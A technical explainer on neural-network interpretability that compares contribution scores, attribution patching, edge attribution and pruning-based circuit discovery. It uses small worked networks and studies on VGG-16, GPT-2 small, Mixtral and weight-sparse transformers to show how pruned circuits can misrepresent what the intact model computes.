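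Khakzar and colleagues rank the neurons of all layers in a single list, instead of selecting a fixed share from each layer, because completeness makes every score an amount of the same output. A score of 0.2 therefore represents the same amount in layer 3 as in layer 10. The comparison is still not entirely even, because the total to be divided differs from layer to layer. Biases in later layers can produce some output even when a layer outputs only zeros. In a layer with many active neurons, the total is also divided among more of them, which lowers the typical score.

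### Two units that can each do the job

The scores can disagree completely about redundant units. Suppose that an output depends on two units u and v as

y = min(1, u + v),

and that both have an activation of 1. Their sum is 2, but the output cannot exceed 1. Either unit alone would be enough, so this is an OR gate.

Suppose the output is min(1, u + v), and units u and v both have activation 1. Removing u leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so the ablation effect of u is 0, and the same is true of v. The gradient is also 0 for each unit, because a small change in either activation leaves the sum above 1. Both measures therefore score each unit's contribution as 0, although removing both units would reduce the output to 0.

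The Shapley value averages each unit's contribution over the two possible orders of adding the units. The first unit added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second doesn't change it. Each unit is first in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2.

Integrated gradients scale both units by the same factor α, from 0 to 1, so the output is min(1, 2α). The slope with respect to each unit is 1 while α is below 1/2 and 0 above that, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the activation of 1 gives each unit a score of 1/2. The two scores add up to the full output of 1, as completeness requires.

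The table compares this case with an AND gate, y = max(0, u + v − 1), whose output is 1 only if both units are active.

| Score | OR gate: u, v | AND gate: u, v |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Activation times gradient | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

A researcher who keeps only units with a high ablation effect will discard both members of a redundant pair and lose the output. Shapley values and integrated gradients avoid this, but they do not show whether the units replace each other or depend on each other. The scores are the same for the OR gate, where one unit can safely be removed, and the AND gate, where neither can.

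Redundancy can also lower each unit's score. If ten units were each enough on their own to bring the output to 1, each would score 1/10, and a cutoff of 0.2 would remove all ten.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also give different scores. If u in the OR gate had an activation of 2 instead of 1, the Shapley values would still be 1/2 each, because either unit alone could produce the full output. Integrated gradients would give u 2/3 and v 1/3, in proportion to their activations.

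### Attribution patching

In transformers, researchers usually measure a unit's effect against its activation on an altered prompt instead of against zero. Let a be the activation on the normal prompt, a′ the activation on the altered one, and L a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a with a′ as

(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a.

An attention head outputs a list of numbers, so the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. When a′ = 0, the score is again activation times gradient, apart from the sign.

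Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the technique for language models as a fast substitute for activation patching. It takes two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one separately at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, and Nanda estimates that it is 30,000 times faster.

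The scores of the heads in one layer add up to the layer's score, but Nanda warns against adding scores from different layers. A head in layer 7 may affect the output partly through a head in layer 8, and the sum would count that shared effect twice.

The scores depend on which prompt the researcher uses to compute the gradient. Kramár and colleagues use the normal prompt, as in the formula above. Nanda uses the altered prompt and estimates the effect of restoring the normal activation. Suppose u and v in the OR gate are 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered one. The gradient on the normal prompt gives both units a score of 0, while the gradient on the altered prompt gives each a score of 1, so the scores sum to 2, twice the actual change.

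A similar flat region occurs inside attention heads. A head divides its attention among positions with softmax, a function that turns scores into shares that add up to 1. If one position already receives nearly all the attention, a small change to the scores barely moves the shares, so the gradient is close to zero. But replacing the head's query or key with the one from another prompt can still move the attention to other positions. Kramár and colleagues correct for this by computing the new attention shares exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. This adds less computation than two forward passes.

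Kramár and colleagues also found that estimates can be unreliable when a unit's effects nearly cancel. A unit may affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. A 10% overestimate of the indirect effect's size changes it to −0.99 and reduces the estimated total to 0.01. They therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. A unit whose effects cancel in the full calculation will usually have a larger estimated effect in at least one of these passes.

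### Scores for edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use attribution patching to score edges, a method they call edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v),

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the normal and altered prompts. The input of v is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the same gradient applies to every edge that leads into it. EAP can therefore score every edge in GPT-2 small with the same two forward passes and one backward pass.

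EAP does not work with KL divergence. Before the researcher replaces any activation, the divergence from the full model is zero, its lowest possible value. The slope at a minimum is zero, so every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues instead use task-specific measures, such as the logit difference.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address both this problem and the flat regions by combining EAP with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on blends of the two prompts. Words cannot be blended, but a model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and these can. If e and e′ are the embeddings of the normal and altered prompts, the score of an edge is

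(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′))/∂(input of v), summed over k = 1, …, m.

The last blend, with k = m, is the normal prompt, so EAP-IG with m = 1 is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which takes five forward and five backward passes, plus one forward pass on the altered prompt. Since the output on an earlier blend differs from the output on the normal prompt, KL divergence has a usable slope there.

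For image classifiers, the usual advice is to take 20 to 300 steps. Hanna and colleagues suggest that five may be enough here because the activations on two similar prompts are closer together than those on a photograph and a black image. They also describe a simpler variant that averages only the gradients on the normal and altered prompts. In the OR gate, these gradients are 0 and 1, so the variant gives each unit the correct score of 1/2.

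EAP-IG does not guarantee completeness, so the scores in a layer need not add up to the change in L. This is because the embeddings move in a straight line from one prompt to the other, but the activations deeper in the network generally do not. Another version of the method blends the activations themselves. It repeats the m steps for each layer, so it needs more compute as the model gets deeper.

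### From scores to a sub-network

Applying a cutoff to the scores gives a sub-network. Khakzar and colleagues choose a sparsity, rank all the network's neurons together by score, and keep those above the cutoff for that sparsity. Syed and colleagues keep the k edges with the highest absolute scores. Sun keeps the top 200 edges of Gemma 2 2B, about 0.25% of the total.

Ranking units by the absolute value of their scores keeps those that work against the behaviour, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name. Ranking by signed score would drop them.

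Keeping only the highest-scoring edges can leave some of them with no path to the output. Suppose an edge from a head in layer 2 to a head in layer 5 has a high score, but every edge that leaves the layer 5 head falls just below the cutoff. The high-scoring edge then has no effect on the output. Hanna and colleagues avoid this with a greedy search that begins at the logits. At each step, the search considers only edges that lead into a component already in the circuit. It adds the edge with the highest absolute score, along with the component that edge comes from, so every edge in the circuit has a path to the output. However, a high-scoring edge far from the output can be added only after weaker edges have connected it.

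At the end, Hanna and colleagues remove any components that still lack a connection back to the input. Searching from the input instead would guarantee that connection but could leave components with no route to the output. The researchers believe that finding the best circuit connected at both ends is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known.

Gradient estimates are sometimes far from the true effects, so a researcher can also use the scores as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues measure each unit's true effect by activation patching, starting with the highest-scoring units, and discard those that scored high by mistake. To check for important units that scored low, they patch random groups of the remaining units. Syed and colleagues propose running EAP first and then running ACDC on the edges that EAP keeps.

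### Shapley values for whole networks

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, were the first to calculate approximate Shapley values for all the filters of a large image classifier. A filter is the set of weights that produces one channel. Their classifier, Inception-v3, classifies ImageNet photographs and has 17,216 filters before its last layer. They calculated the values over sets of filters from all layers together, so the values account for interactions between layers, unlike the Shapley value that Khakzar and colleagues define. They removed filters by mean ablation and measured the accuracy of the whole network over many images.

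The algorithm removes filters in a random order and credits each one with the drop in accuracy that follows. It skips the rest of an order once accuracy has collapsed, because removing the remaining filters would barely change it. It also stops sampling filters that are clearly inside or outside the top 100 and continues sampling only the uncertain ones. Each shortcut made the calculation about ten times faster.

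The network's accuracy depended heavily on a few filters. Removing the ten with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 filters at random made no difference. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, an earlier method based on integrated gradients, twice as many had to be removed to cause the same drop in accuracy. These tests show that the top filters are necessary for the network's general accuracy, but they don't show whether the 30 filters could classify anything by themselves, or which filters produced the answer for a particular photograph.

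Ghorbani and Zou also used negative values to repair a network. A classifier that judged gender from photographs of faces was right for only 54.7% of Black women. After the researchers removed the filters that most reduced accuracy on a balanced set of faces, the figure rose to 81.9%, and accuracy on the whole set rose from 84.9% to 91.7%.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extended the approach to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters by their count. Each of the model's 32 layers has eight blocks called experts and uses two of them for each token. The researchers treated the 256 experts as the units. They sampled 1,000 orders and measured performance on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. This took just under nine days on one A100 graphics processor, even though they reduced the precision of the model's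 weights to save time.

One expert in an early layer contributed far more than the rest. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in the same layer made no significant difference. The researchers then used the arithmetic scores to choose which experts to remove and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by only 14% from its initial level of about 65%, but removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced it to zero.

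Dixit and colleagues suggest that removing 70 experts caused only a small loss because some experts may be redundant. The scores alone cannot confirm this because, as in the OR gate, a unit's own score does not show whether another unit could replace it. They suggest analysing pairs of units to find out. Computing Shapley values for 256 experts took nine days, and since each expert is a very large unit, the method is far from practical for single neurons in a model of this size.

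Dixit and colleagues' method can handle outputs made of more than one number. If the output is an image, a unit's contribution is also an image, with one value for each pixel, which they call a Shapley mode. They calculated one for each of the 1,987 filters in a network that generates faces and found groups of filters for hair colour and for teeth. When they removed the teeth group, a face that had been smiling with visible teeth smiled with closed lips.

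### Scoring once or after every removal

Iterative pruning can use the same formulas. Khakzar and colleagues describe a greedy pruning algorithm that, like NeuronMCT, ranks neurons by activation times gradient. The greedy algorithm removes the lowest-ranked neurons, runs the smaller network, and recalculates the scores before removing more. NeuronMCT instead calculates all its scores in the intact network and then makes one selection.

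Recalculating ablation effects after each removal can help. In the OR gate, both units have an effect of 0 at first. Once pruning removes u, the output depends entirely on v, so v's effect rises to 1 and pruning keeps it. Selecting by the original effects would have given no reason to keep either unit.

But the new scores are measured on a different network. Suppose that an output is u + w, where u has an activation of 1 and w is a ReLU neuron in a later layer that computes max(0, 1 − 2u). In the intact network, w has an activation of 0 and the output of 1 comes from u. If u is removed, w's activation rises to 1 and the output remains 1. Both units therefore start with an ablation effect of 0. If pruning removes u first, the effect of w rises to 1, and the procedure keeps a neuron that contributed nothing to the original output. NeuronMCT gives u a score of 1 and w a score of 0.

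Shapley values over a whole network do not fall clearly on either side. Ghorbani and Zou calculate them once, without selecting anything along the way, but the calculation includes networks with units removed from other layers. In this example, keeping only w gives the full output of 1, as does keeping only u. Both get a Shapley value of 1/2, even though w is dead in the intact network.

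## How pruning can select neurons that the input never activated

Pruning can keep a neuron that was inactive on the input being explained, because removing other neurons may activate it. A network of four ReLU neurons is enough to show this, and Khakzar and colleagues found the same effect in VGG-16.

### Two sub-networks with the same output

The small network takes a single number x and has two layers of two neurons each:

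a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(x),

b₁ = ReLU(a₂) and b₂ = ReLU(a₁ − 2a₂),

y = b₁ + b₂.

On the input x = 1, a₁, a₂ and b₁ are all 1. The sum entering b₂ is 1 − 2 = −1, so b₂ outputs 0 and is dead. The output y is 1, and all of it comes through a₂ and b₁.

Suppose a researcher wants the smallest sub-network that still outputs 1. A single neuron is not enough, because the signal has to pass through both layers. Of the six pairs, two work: a₂ and b₁, the route the signal took in the full network, and a₁ and b₂. In the second pair, a₂ has been removed, so the sum entering b₂ is 1 − 0 = 1. This switches b₂ on, and y is again 1.

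The pruning objective scores these pairs equally, since both have two neurons and match the output exactly. Which pair a search returns depends on incidental details, such as the order in which it removes neurons. Suppose a search removes neurons one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the output. It ends with a₂ and b₁ if it starts by removing a₁, and with a₁ and b₂ if it starts by removing a₂.

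The intact network and both pairs output x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so testing more inputs would not tell the pairs apart. In the intact network b₂ never activates, yet a sub-network that depends on it always gives the right output. To distinguish the pairs, the researcher has to look at the activations inside the intact network.

### How the scores rate the four neurons

The table gives the contribution scores of the four neurons at x = 1, calculated for one layer at a time and with zero as the baseline.

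| Neuron | Activation | Ablation effect | Activation times gradient | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| a₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| b₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four scores give b₂ zero, so none of them would select the dead neuron. They disagree about a₁ and a₂.

The ablation effect of a₂ is 0, although the whole output came through a₂. Removing a₂ deactivates b₁ but activates b₂, which exactly replaces the lost output. The backup heads in GPT-2 small similarly hide the importance of the name mover heads.

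Gradients avoid this mistake because they only measure the effect of small changes. A small change in a₁ moves the sum entering b₂ slightly away from −1, which is not enough to switch b₂ on, so the slope is 0. A small change in a₂ passes through b₁ unchanged, so the slope is 1. Integrated gradients scale a₁ and a₂ together by a factor α. The sum entering b₂ is then α − 2α = −α, which is never positive, and the slopes stay at 0 and 1 as α varies.

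The Shapley value also depends on what each neuron does on its own. If a₁ joins first, b₂ switches on and the output rises to 1. If a₂ joins first, the output rises to 1 through b₁. The first neuron to join gets all the credit, so each neuron's average is 1/2. But a₁ connects only to b₂, which was off, so a₁ had no influence on the actual output. Its credit comes entirely from what b₂ would do without a₂. The guarantee that dead neurons score zero therefore does not extend to active neurons that feed a dead one.

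In this network, integrated gradients reflect what happened better than the Shapley value they approximate, but adding a bias can change that. Suppose b₂ is ReLU(a₁ − 2a₂ + 0.5). At full activation the sum is −0.5, so b₂ is still off and y is still 1. During the scaling the sum is 0.5 − α, so b₂ is on for the first half of the path. The average slope for a₁ is then 1/2. The slope for a₂ is −1 in the first half and 1 in the second, which averages to 0. Integrated gradients therefore give a higher score to a₁, which had no influence, than to a₂, which produced the output. Activation times gradient still gives 0 for a₁ and 1 for a₂.

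### Why a dead neuron scores zero

Khakzar and colleagues prove that a dead neuron always has a Shapley value of zero within its layer. Each neuron in the next layer computes a sum to which neuron j contributes only its activation times a weight. Removing neuron j means setting its activation to 0. If neuron j is dead, its activation is already 0, so removing it changes neither these sums nor anything computed from them, whichever other neurons are present. Every difference f(C ∪ {j}) − f(C) in the Shapley formula is therefore 0, and so is their weighted average, which is the Shapley value.

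The ablation effect is one of these differences, so it is also 0. Activation times gradient and integrated gradients both multiply by the neuron's activation, which is 0, so both scores are 0 whatever the slope.

The proof assumes that removing a neuron means setting its activation to zero. Mean ablation would instead raise a dead neuron's activation from 0 to its average, which could change the output. The absence of a pattern can also be evidence. Suppose a classifier's logit for "horse" is 3 − 2s, where s is the activation of a neuron that detects stripes. On a photograph of a horse, s is 0 and the logit is 3. Zero ablation changes nothing, so the stripe detector gets no credit. Replacing s with its value on a photograph of a zebra, say 1, lowers the logit to 1. Anyone asking why the network classified the animal as a horse and not as a zebra would want to know about the stripe detector.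 Khakzar and colleagues present this as an assumption when they "posit" that a dead neuron does not contribute.

The definition also requires activations of exactly zero, which ReLU often produces. GPT-2 uses a smoother function called GELU, which turns most negative sums into small negative outputs. An attention head outputs a list of numbers that are rarely all zero. Almost no unit in such a model is dead, so we would learn little about it by counting dead neurons.

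The proof applies only to Shapley values computed over one layer at a time. A dead neuron can still have a nonzero Shapley value when the values are computed over a whole network. For example, the dead neuron b₂ gets 1/6 when they are computed over all four neurons of the small network.

### An algorithm built to find irrelevant pathways

Khakzar and colleagues wrote an algorithm, pathological greedy pruning, that deliberately looks for such pathways to show that the pruning objective permits them in a real classifier. Like NeuronMCT, it ranks neurons by activation times gradient, but it recalculates the scores after each removal. At each step it removes the neurons with the lowest scores above zero.

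The algorithm is pathological because it only removes neurons with scores above zero. An ordinary greedy search would remove the dead neurons first, because zero is the lowest possible score. This algorithm keeps them and removes active neurons with low scores instead. Each removal changes the sums in the next layer, and some dead neurons become active. Their scores are then no longer zero, so the algorithm ranks them with the other neurons when deciding which to keep in the pathway.

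A neuron's score does not reflect whether removing it will activate another neuron. Suppose an active neuron p adds 0.05 to the output by one route and also lowers the sum of an inactive neuron q by 0.8, to −0.3. While q is off, the slope through it is 0, so p's score is only 0.05 and the algorithm removes p early. The sum of q then rises to 0.5. If q has a weight of 0.6 in the output, it now adds 0.3, and its score is six times p's. The output has risen by 0.25, although p's score predicted a fall of 0.05.

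The algorithm never compares the pruned network's output with the original output. It relies on the assumption that removing low-scoring neurons changes the output little, but the example shows that this is not always true. Khakzar and colleagues state that the resulting pathway produces the same response, but they give no figures for how closely the responses match.

### Dead neurons in VGG-16

The team ran several methods on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they selected a pathway at 90% sparsity and counted how many of its neurons had been dead in the intact network. About 69% of the neurons selected by pathological greedy pruning had been dead.

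Khakzar and colleagues also tested Distillation Guided Routing, a method from Wang, Su and colleagues that learns a gate for each channel under a penalty on large gates. Khakzar and colleagues formulate it with one gate per neuron instead. When all the gates started at 1, as in the original method, about 8% of the selected neurons were dead in the original network. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the pathways differed more from the set of originally active neurons. All the pruning methods also selected some dead neurons at 80% and 99% sparsity.

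To interpret these shares, we need to know how many neurons are dead to begin with. *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation* (Khakzar, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, reports that an image activates roughly 60% of the neurons in a VGG network on average. If a tenth of the neurons were chosen at random, about 40% of those chosen would therefore be dead. The share is well above that for greedy pruning, as intended, and far below it for Distillation Guided Routing with gates started at 1, which therefore mostly keeps neurons that the photograph activated.

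The 60% figure also suggests how much greedy pruning disturbs the network. As written, the algorithm can't remove a neuron while it is dead. If 40% of the neurons are dead at the start and only 10% of all neurons remain at the end, at least three-quarters of the dead ones must have become active before the algorithm removed them.

The 69% is evidence that VGG-16 contains many such pathways, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary pruning finds one, because nobody would use this algorithm to explain a network. The 8% is a better guide to practice, though it comes from one method on one network. It also doesn't show how much the selected pathways depend on the previously dead neurons, which might supply a small part of the output or be indispensable. Removing these neurons from the finished pathways and measuring the output again would have answered this, but the paper reports no such test.

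Pathways selected by NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad contain no dead neurons, because dead neurons score zero and the cutoff is above zero. A method that chose active neurons at random would also select no dead ones. Counting dead neurons can therefore expose a fault in pruning, but it can't show that contribution scores pick the right neurons.

### Why the starting values of the gates matter

Khakzar and colleagues point out that the 2018 paper started all gates at 1 without discussing the choice. The four-neuron network suggests why this starting value has such a large effect.

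When every gate is 1, the gated network is the same as the intact network. Its output matches the target, so the first term of the loss is at its minimum and has no slope. At first, only the penalty moves the gates, and it lowers them all by the same amount. If every gate has the value g, the sum entering b₂ is g − 2g = −g, so b₂ stays off. The output has fallen to g², so the first term begins to push the gates of a₂ and b₁ back up. It doesn't push up the gates of a₁ and b₂, so the penalty lowers them to 0, and the search ends with a₂ and b₁, the route that the signal took.

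With random gates, the sum entering b₂ is g₁ − 2g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the gates of a₁ and a₂. This sum is positive when g₁ is more than twice g₂, which happens in a quarter of random starts. In those cases b₂ is on before the search takes its first step.

Suppose that the gates start at 0.9 for a₁, 0.3 for a₂, 0.5 for b₁ and 0.8 for b₂. The output is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.39,

and the search has to raise it to 1. Raising the gate of a₂ would help b₁ but would hurt b₂ more, since the slope is 0.5 − 2 × 0.8 = −1.1. Gradient descent therefore lowers the gate of a₂, the neuron that carried the original signal, and raises the gate of a₁. The search ends with a₁ and b₂.

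The objective is the same in both cases, but starting the gates at 1 keeps the search close to the intact network, so it tends to find a solution that resembles what the network did. In a large network, some dead neurons can still switch on during the search, because the gates soon differ from one another and do not scale the biases. This is a likely reason why 8% of the neurons selected in VGG-16 had been dead.

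Khakzar and colleagues found that starting the gates at 1 produced pathways closer to those from integrated gradients than random starts did. They think this is why Wang, Su and colleagues obtained meaningful pathways. The useful results of 2018, such as groups of photographs with a similar layout, may therefore be due more to the gates' starting values than to the objective, so they are compatible with the objection to pruning.

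### Images reconstructed from a pathway

A count of dead neurons does not show which patterns a pathway responds to, so Khakzar and colleagues used feature visualisation, which searches for an image that makes a network respond as strongly as possible. Gradient descent changes the image's pixels while the network's weights stay fixed. Without further constraints, the result is often meaningless noise, so the team used standard techniques that favour natural-looking images.

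They applied this to the "fig" response of VGG-16, restricting the network to a different pathway each time. The full network gave an image with features of figs in general. With only the neurons that were active on a particular photograph, the search produced an image similar to that photograph. With the pathways selected by NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad at 98% sparsity, the search reproduced the figs but not the rest of the photograph. Pathways from pruning gave images resembling noise, except those from Distillation Guided Routing with gates started at 1.

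In a second test, the team took each pathway's top-ranked neuron in the last convolutional layer and generated an image that excited that neuron in the full network. For a photograph of a bird, the contribution methods picked a neuron that responds to a bird's eye, and Distillation Guided Routing started at 1 picked one related to feathers. The top neurons from the other pruning methods had no visible connection to the photograph.

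These images are the most direct evidence that many pathways selected by pruning have little to do with the input. They are weaker evidence that the contribution scores rank active neurons correctly, because keeping all the active neurons, without ranking them, was enough to recover something like the photograph. The ranking appears to add the focus on the figs, but confirming this would require a comparison with 2% of the neurons, drawn at random from the active ones. Judging whether an image looks like figs or noise is also subjective, and the paper's argument rests on a few examples.

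### Testing pathways through the pixels they depend on

Khakzar and colleagues also tested their pathways quantitatively. They worked out which pixels a pathway depends on, then checked whether those pixels matter to the network.

This uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear in pieces. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixels, and the gradient gives the weights. How far the image can change before a neuron switches depends on the neuron's sum z, before ReLU, and on how quickly the pixels can change it. The distance is

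|z| / ‖∇z‖,

where ‖∇z‖ is the length of the gradient of z with respect to the pixels. If z is 0.5 and the length is 2, the nearest image that brings the neuron to its switching point is 0.25 away. The smallest such distance over all neurons is the radius within which the network's gradient stays constant. In a full network this radius can be tiny, because some neuron is usually close to switching, so the gradient may change abruptly between almost identical images.

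The team computes what it calls the pathway gradient by letting only the selected neurons respond to changes in the image. It freezes every other neuron at its activation on the original image, so that neuron can't switch on or off. The selected neurons are all active, so their sums are above zero, and therefore the radius is too. The team concludes that the pathway is locally linear and uses its gradient as a map of the important pixels.

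The proof shows only that the region's radius is above zero. The same formula also gives the full network a radius above zero, unless some neuron's sum is exactly 0. It does the same for a pathway that includes dead neurons, as long as their sums are below zero. The size of the region matters in practice, but the proof sets no minimum.

The team then compared the pixel maps with those of other methods. In the degradation test, they first removed the pixels that were least important according to the map and measured how much the original network's output changed. If the map is good, the output changes little. But the network has never seen images with missing pixels, so its output may change for that reason alone. The team therefore also used ROAR (remove and retrain), in which they removed the most important pixels, retrained the network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. If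 accuracy hardly falls, the map missed the pixels that mattered.

The table shows areas under the curve, and lower is better in all three columns. CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes, and Birdsnap is a set of bird photographs. Grad-CAM is a widely used method that combines the activation maps of the last convolutional layer into a coarse heat map.

| Method | Degradation, ImageNet | ROAR, CIFAR-10 | ROAR, Birdsnap |
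|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value times gradient | 0.043 | 0.723 | 0.242 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronMCT | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |

Scoring neurons and then tracing them back to pixels worked much better than scoring the pixels directly. The proposed explanation is that neighbouring pixels affect the output as a group. Removing one pixel from an image of a fig hardly changes the output, whichever other pixels are present, so each pixel's score is close to zero. A neuron responds to a group of pixels, so its score reflects their combined effect.

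The team also tested the pathway gradient by replacing the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first. The gradient's map changed, as it should if it depends on what the network has learned. Some older methods produce nearly the same map for a random network as for a trained one.

These results show that the selected neurons lead back to pixels that the network needs. Khakzar and colleagues regard them as confirmation that contribution scores select the right pathways, but Grad-CAM did about as well without selecting a pathway, so a good result does not require selecting one.

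More importantly, the team did not test any pruned pathways this way. They considered it senseless because, they argued, pruned pathways do not contain the critical input information and may not be locally linear. But the tests could have checked the first of these reasons. Without results for pruned pathways, we can't use these numbers, which compare neurons with pixels, to compare scoring with pruning.

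The tests also don't show that the selected neurons could produce the output alone. All the other neurons stay frozen at their original activations, so the output on the original image will be the same whichever neurons the researcher selects.

### Limiting the search to active neurons

One fix is to let pruning keep only neurons that the input activated. In the four-neuron network, this rules out b₂ and leaves a₂ and b₁ as the only pair that works.

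Khakzar describes a related technique that masks images instead of neurons. Several methods look for the smallest part of a picture that still gives the same output. Without further constraints, they may find a meaningless pattern of pixels that works, much like an adversarial image. One method blocks gradients through any neuron that was inactive on the original picture, and this restriction alone was quite effective at avoiding such patterns. Khakzar also reports that adversarial changes made only through a critical pathway altered the relevant pixels.

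However, a rule against dead neurons would not exclude every artificial pathway. If b₂ in the small network is changed to ReLU(a₁ − 0.9a₂), its activation on the input x = 1 is 0.1, so it is not dead. The output is 1.1, and about 91% of it comes through a₂ and b₁. Keeping only a₂ and b₁ gives an output of 1. Keeping only a₁ and b₂ also gives 1, because removing a₂ raises b₂ from 0.1 to 1. Both pairs match the original output equally well, and the rule would allow the second pair even though b₂ is ten times as active there as in the intact network.

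## Pruned language-model circuits that compute the answer differently

Pruning an image classifier built from ReLU neurons can switch on a neuron that was dead in the intact network. In language models, where units rarely have an activation of exactly zero, removing some units can instead change the role of another that was already active. That unit may respond to different words or push the output in the opposite direction.

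In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed the 30% of MLP neurons with the smallest incoming weights from GPT-2 small. They left every attention head in place, including all 26 heads in the manually identified circuit for indirect object identification. Accuracy on the task fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, and the average logit difference fell from 2.94 to −2.48, so the pruned model usually scored the wrong name higher than the correct one. The name mover heads still copied whichever name they attended to, but they attended to the wrong one. One of them gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the name it should have copied.

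Faumi and Sumanathilaka think the missing neurons had supplied the heads with information they need about names and positions. They describe these neurons as the largest in the model, which contradicts their own procedure, so the cause remains uncertain. The change of role itself is clear. Removing 30% of the neurons at random also made the average logit difference negative.

This was pruning for compression, with no attempt to preserve the answer, so the damage showed up as errors. A circuit search keeps only removals that leave the answer correct, which makes a change in a component's role much harder to notice.

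### A replication in weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues' circuits, which they extracted from transformers with very few nonzero weights, are among the smallest and clearest in the field. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated their work on a smaller scale and checked whether the circuits match what the intact models do. He trained two-layer models on simple English stories and learned masks for three tasks:

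- **Pronouns.** The model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she".
- **Simplified indirect objects.** The model continues "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", to match the first name.
- **Question marks.** The model ends a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

Gao and colleagues' main result mostly held up. On the two tasks with names, the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model at the same task loss. On the third task, only two of the three weight-sparse models did, by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable.

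Gao and colleagues removed units by mean ablation, while Drori's replication used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits in nearly every comparison. A commenter on the post had generally found the opposite. The experiments below therefore test a close variant of the original procedure, and mean ablation might have given different results.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori first changed the correct answers in the pronoun task to ones a model would not learn from stories. The correct next word became "when" after a female name and "is" after a male name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is".

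Pruning nevertheless found a circuit of about 30 units that did the task with over 95% accuracy. The loss covered every word in the vocabulary, so the circuit had to make "when" or "is" the most likely next word overall, not just rank one above the other. Reaching a similar loss on the real pronoun task took about 10 units.

The real task did need fewer units than the nonsense version, which is somewhat reassuring. But a researcher normally has no nonsense version to compare against, and would consider 30 units a small circuit. A low loss and a small size therefore do not establish that the intact model performs the task at all.

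The model has to distinguish male from female names to choose pronouns, and the nonsense circuit may redirect this real signal to two odd words. In that case, only the first half of the circuit would describe the model correctly.

### An attention head without its pattern

One circuit for the real pronoun task uses a single attention head. In the intact model, this head attends strongly from the end of the prompt to the name. But the pruned circuit contains none of the head's query or key units, which determine where it attends. Without them, every position gets the same attention score, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the prompt.

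The circuit still gives the right pronoun because of the value units it keeps, which determine what the head copies. These units respond strongly to names and very weakly to other words, so an even average over the prompt contains mostly information from the name. Suppose a value unit is 4 on the name and 0 on seven other tokens. A head that gives the name 90% of its attention passes on 3.6, and a head with even attention passes on 4/8 = 0.5. The second signal is weaker but has the same sign, and a later step can amplify it.

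The circuit shows the right head and the information it carries, but not how the head finds the name. A reader would conclude that the model averages over the whole prompt, and would then mispredict its behavior on a sentence with two names, where an average mixes both and a selective head can pick one.

### Units that change their meaning

Drori also compared the activations of individual units in the pruned and intact models. He describes three cases:

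| Unit | In the pruned model | In the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, indirect objects | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Attention output, layer 1, indirect objects | At the last word, shows whether the first name is female | At the last word, does not depend on the first name |
| MLP output, layer 1, question marks | Negative on questions, near zero on other sentences | At the last word, does not separate questions from other sentences |

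In the first and mildest case, the unit's activation is higher for male names than for female names in both models. Pruning would produce the change if it removed an input that raises the activation equally for every name. A label such as "detects female names" would be wrong for the intact model, but the unit distinguishes the same two groups in both.

The other two cases are more serious. In the pruned model, the attention unit helps choose between "him" and "her" by passing on the gender of the first name. In the intact model, its activation at the last word carries no information about the name's gender, so it cannot help in this way. The same is true of the third unit and the question mark. Labels based on these units' activations in the pruned model would describe functions that the units acquired through pruning.

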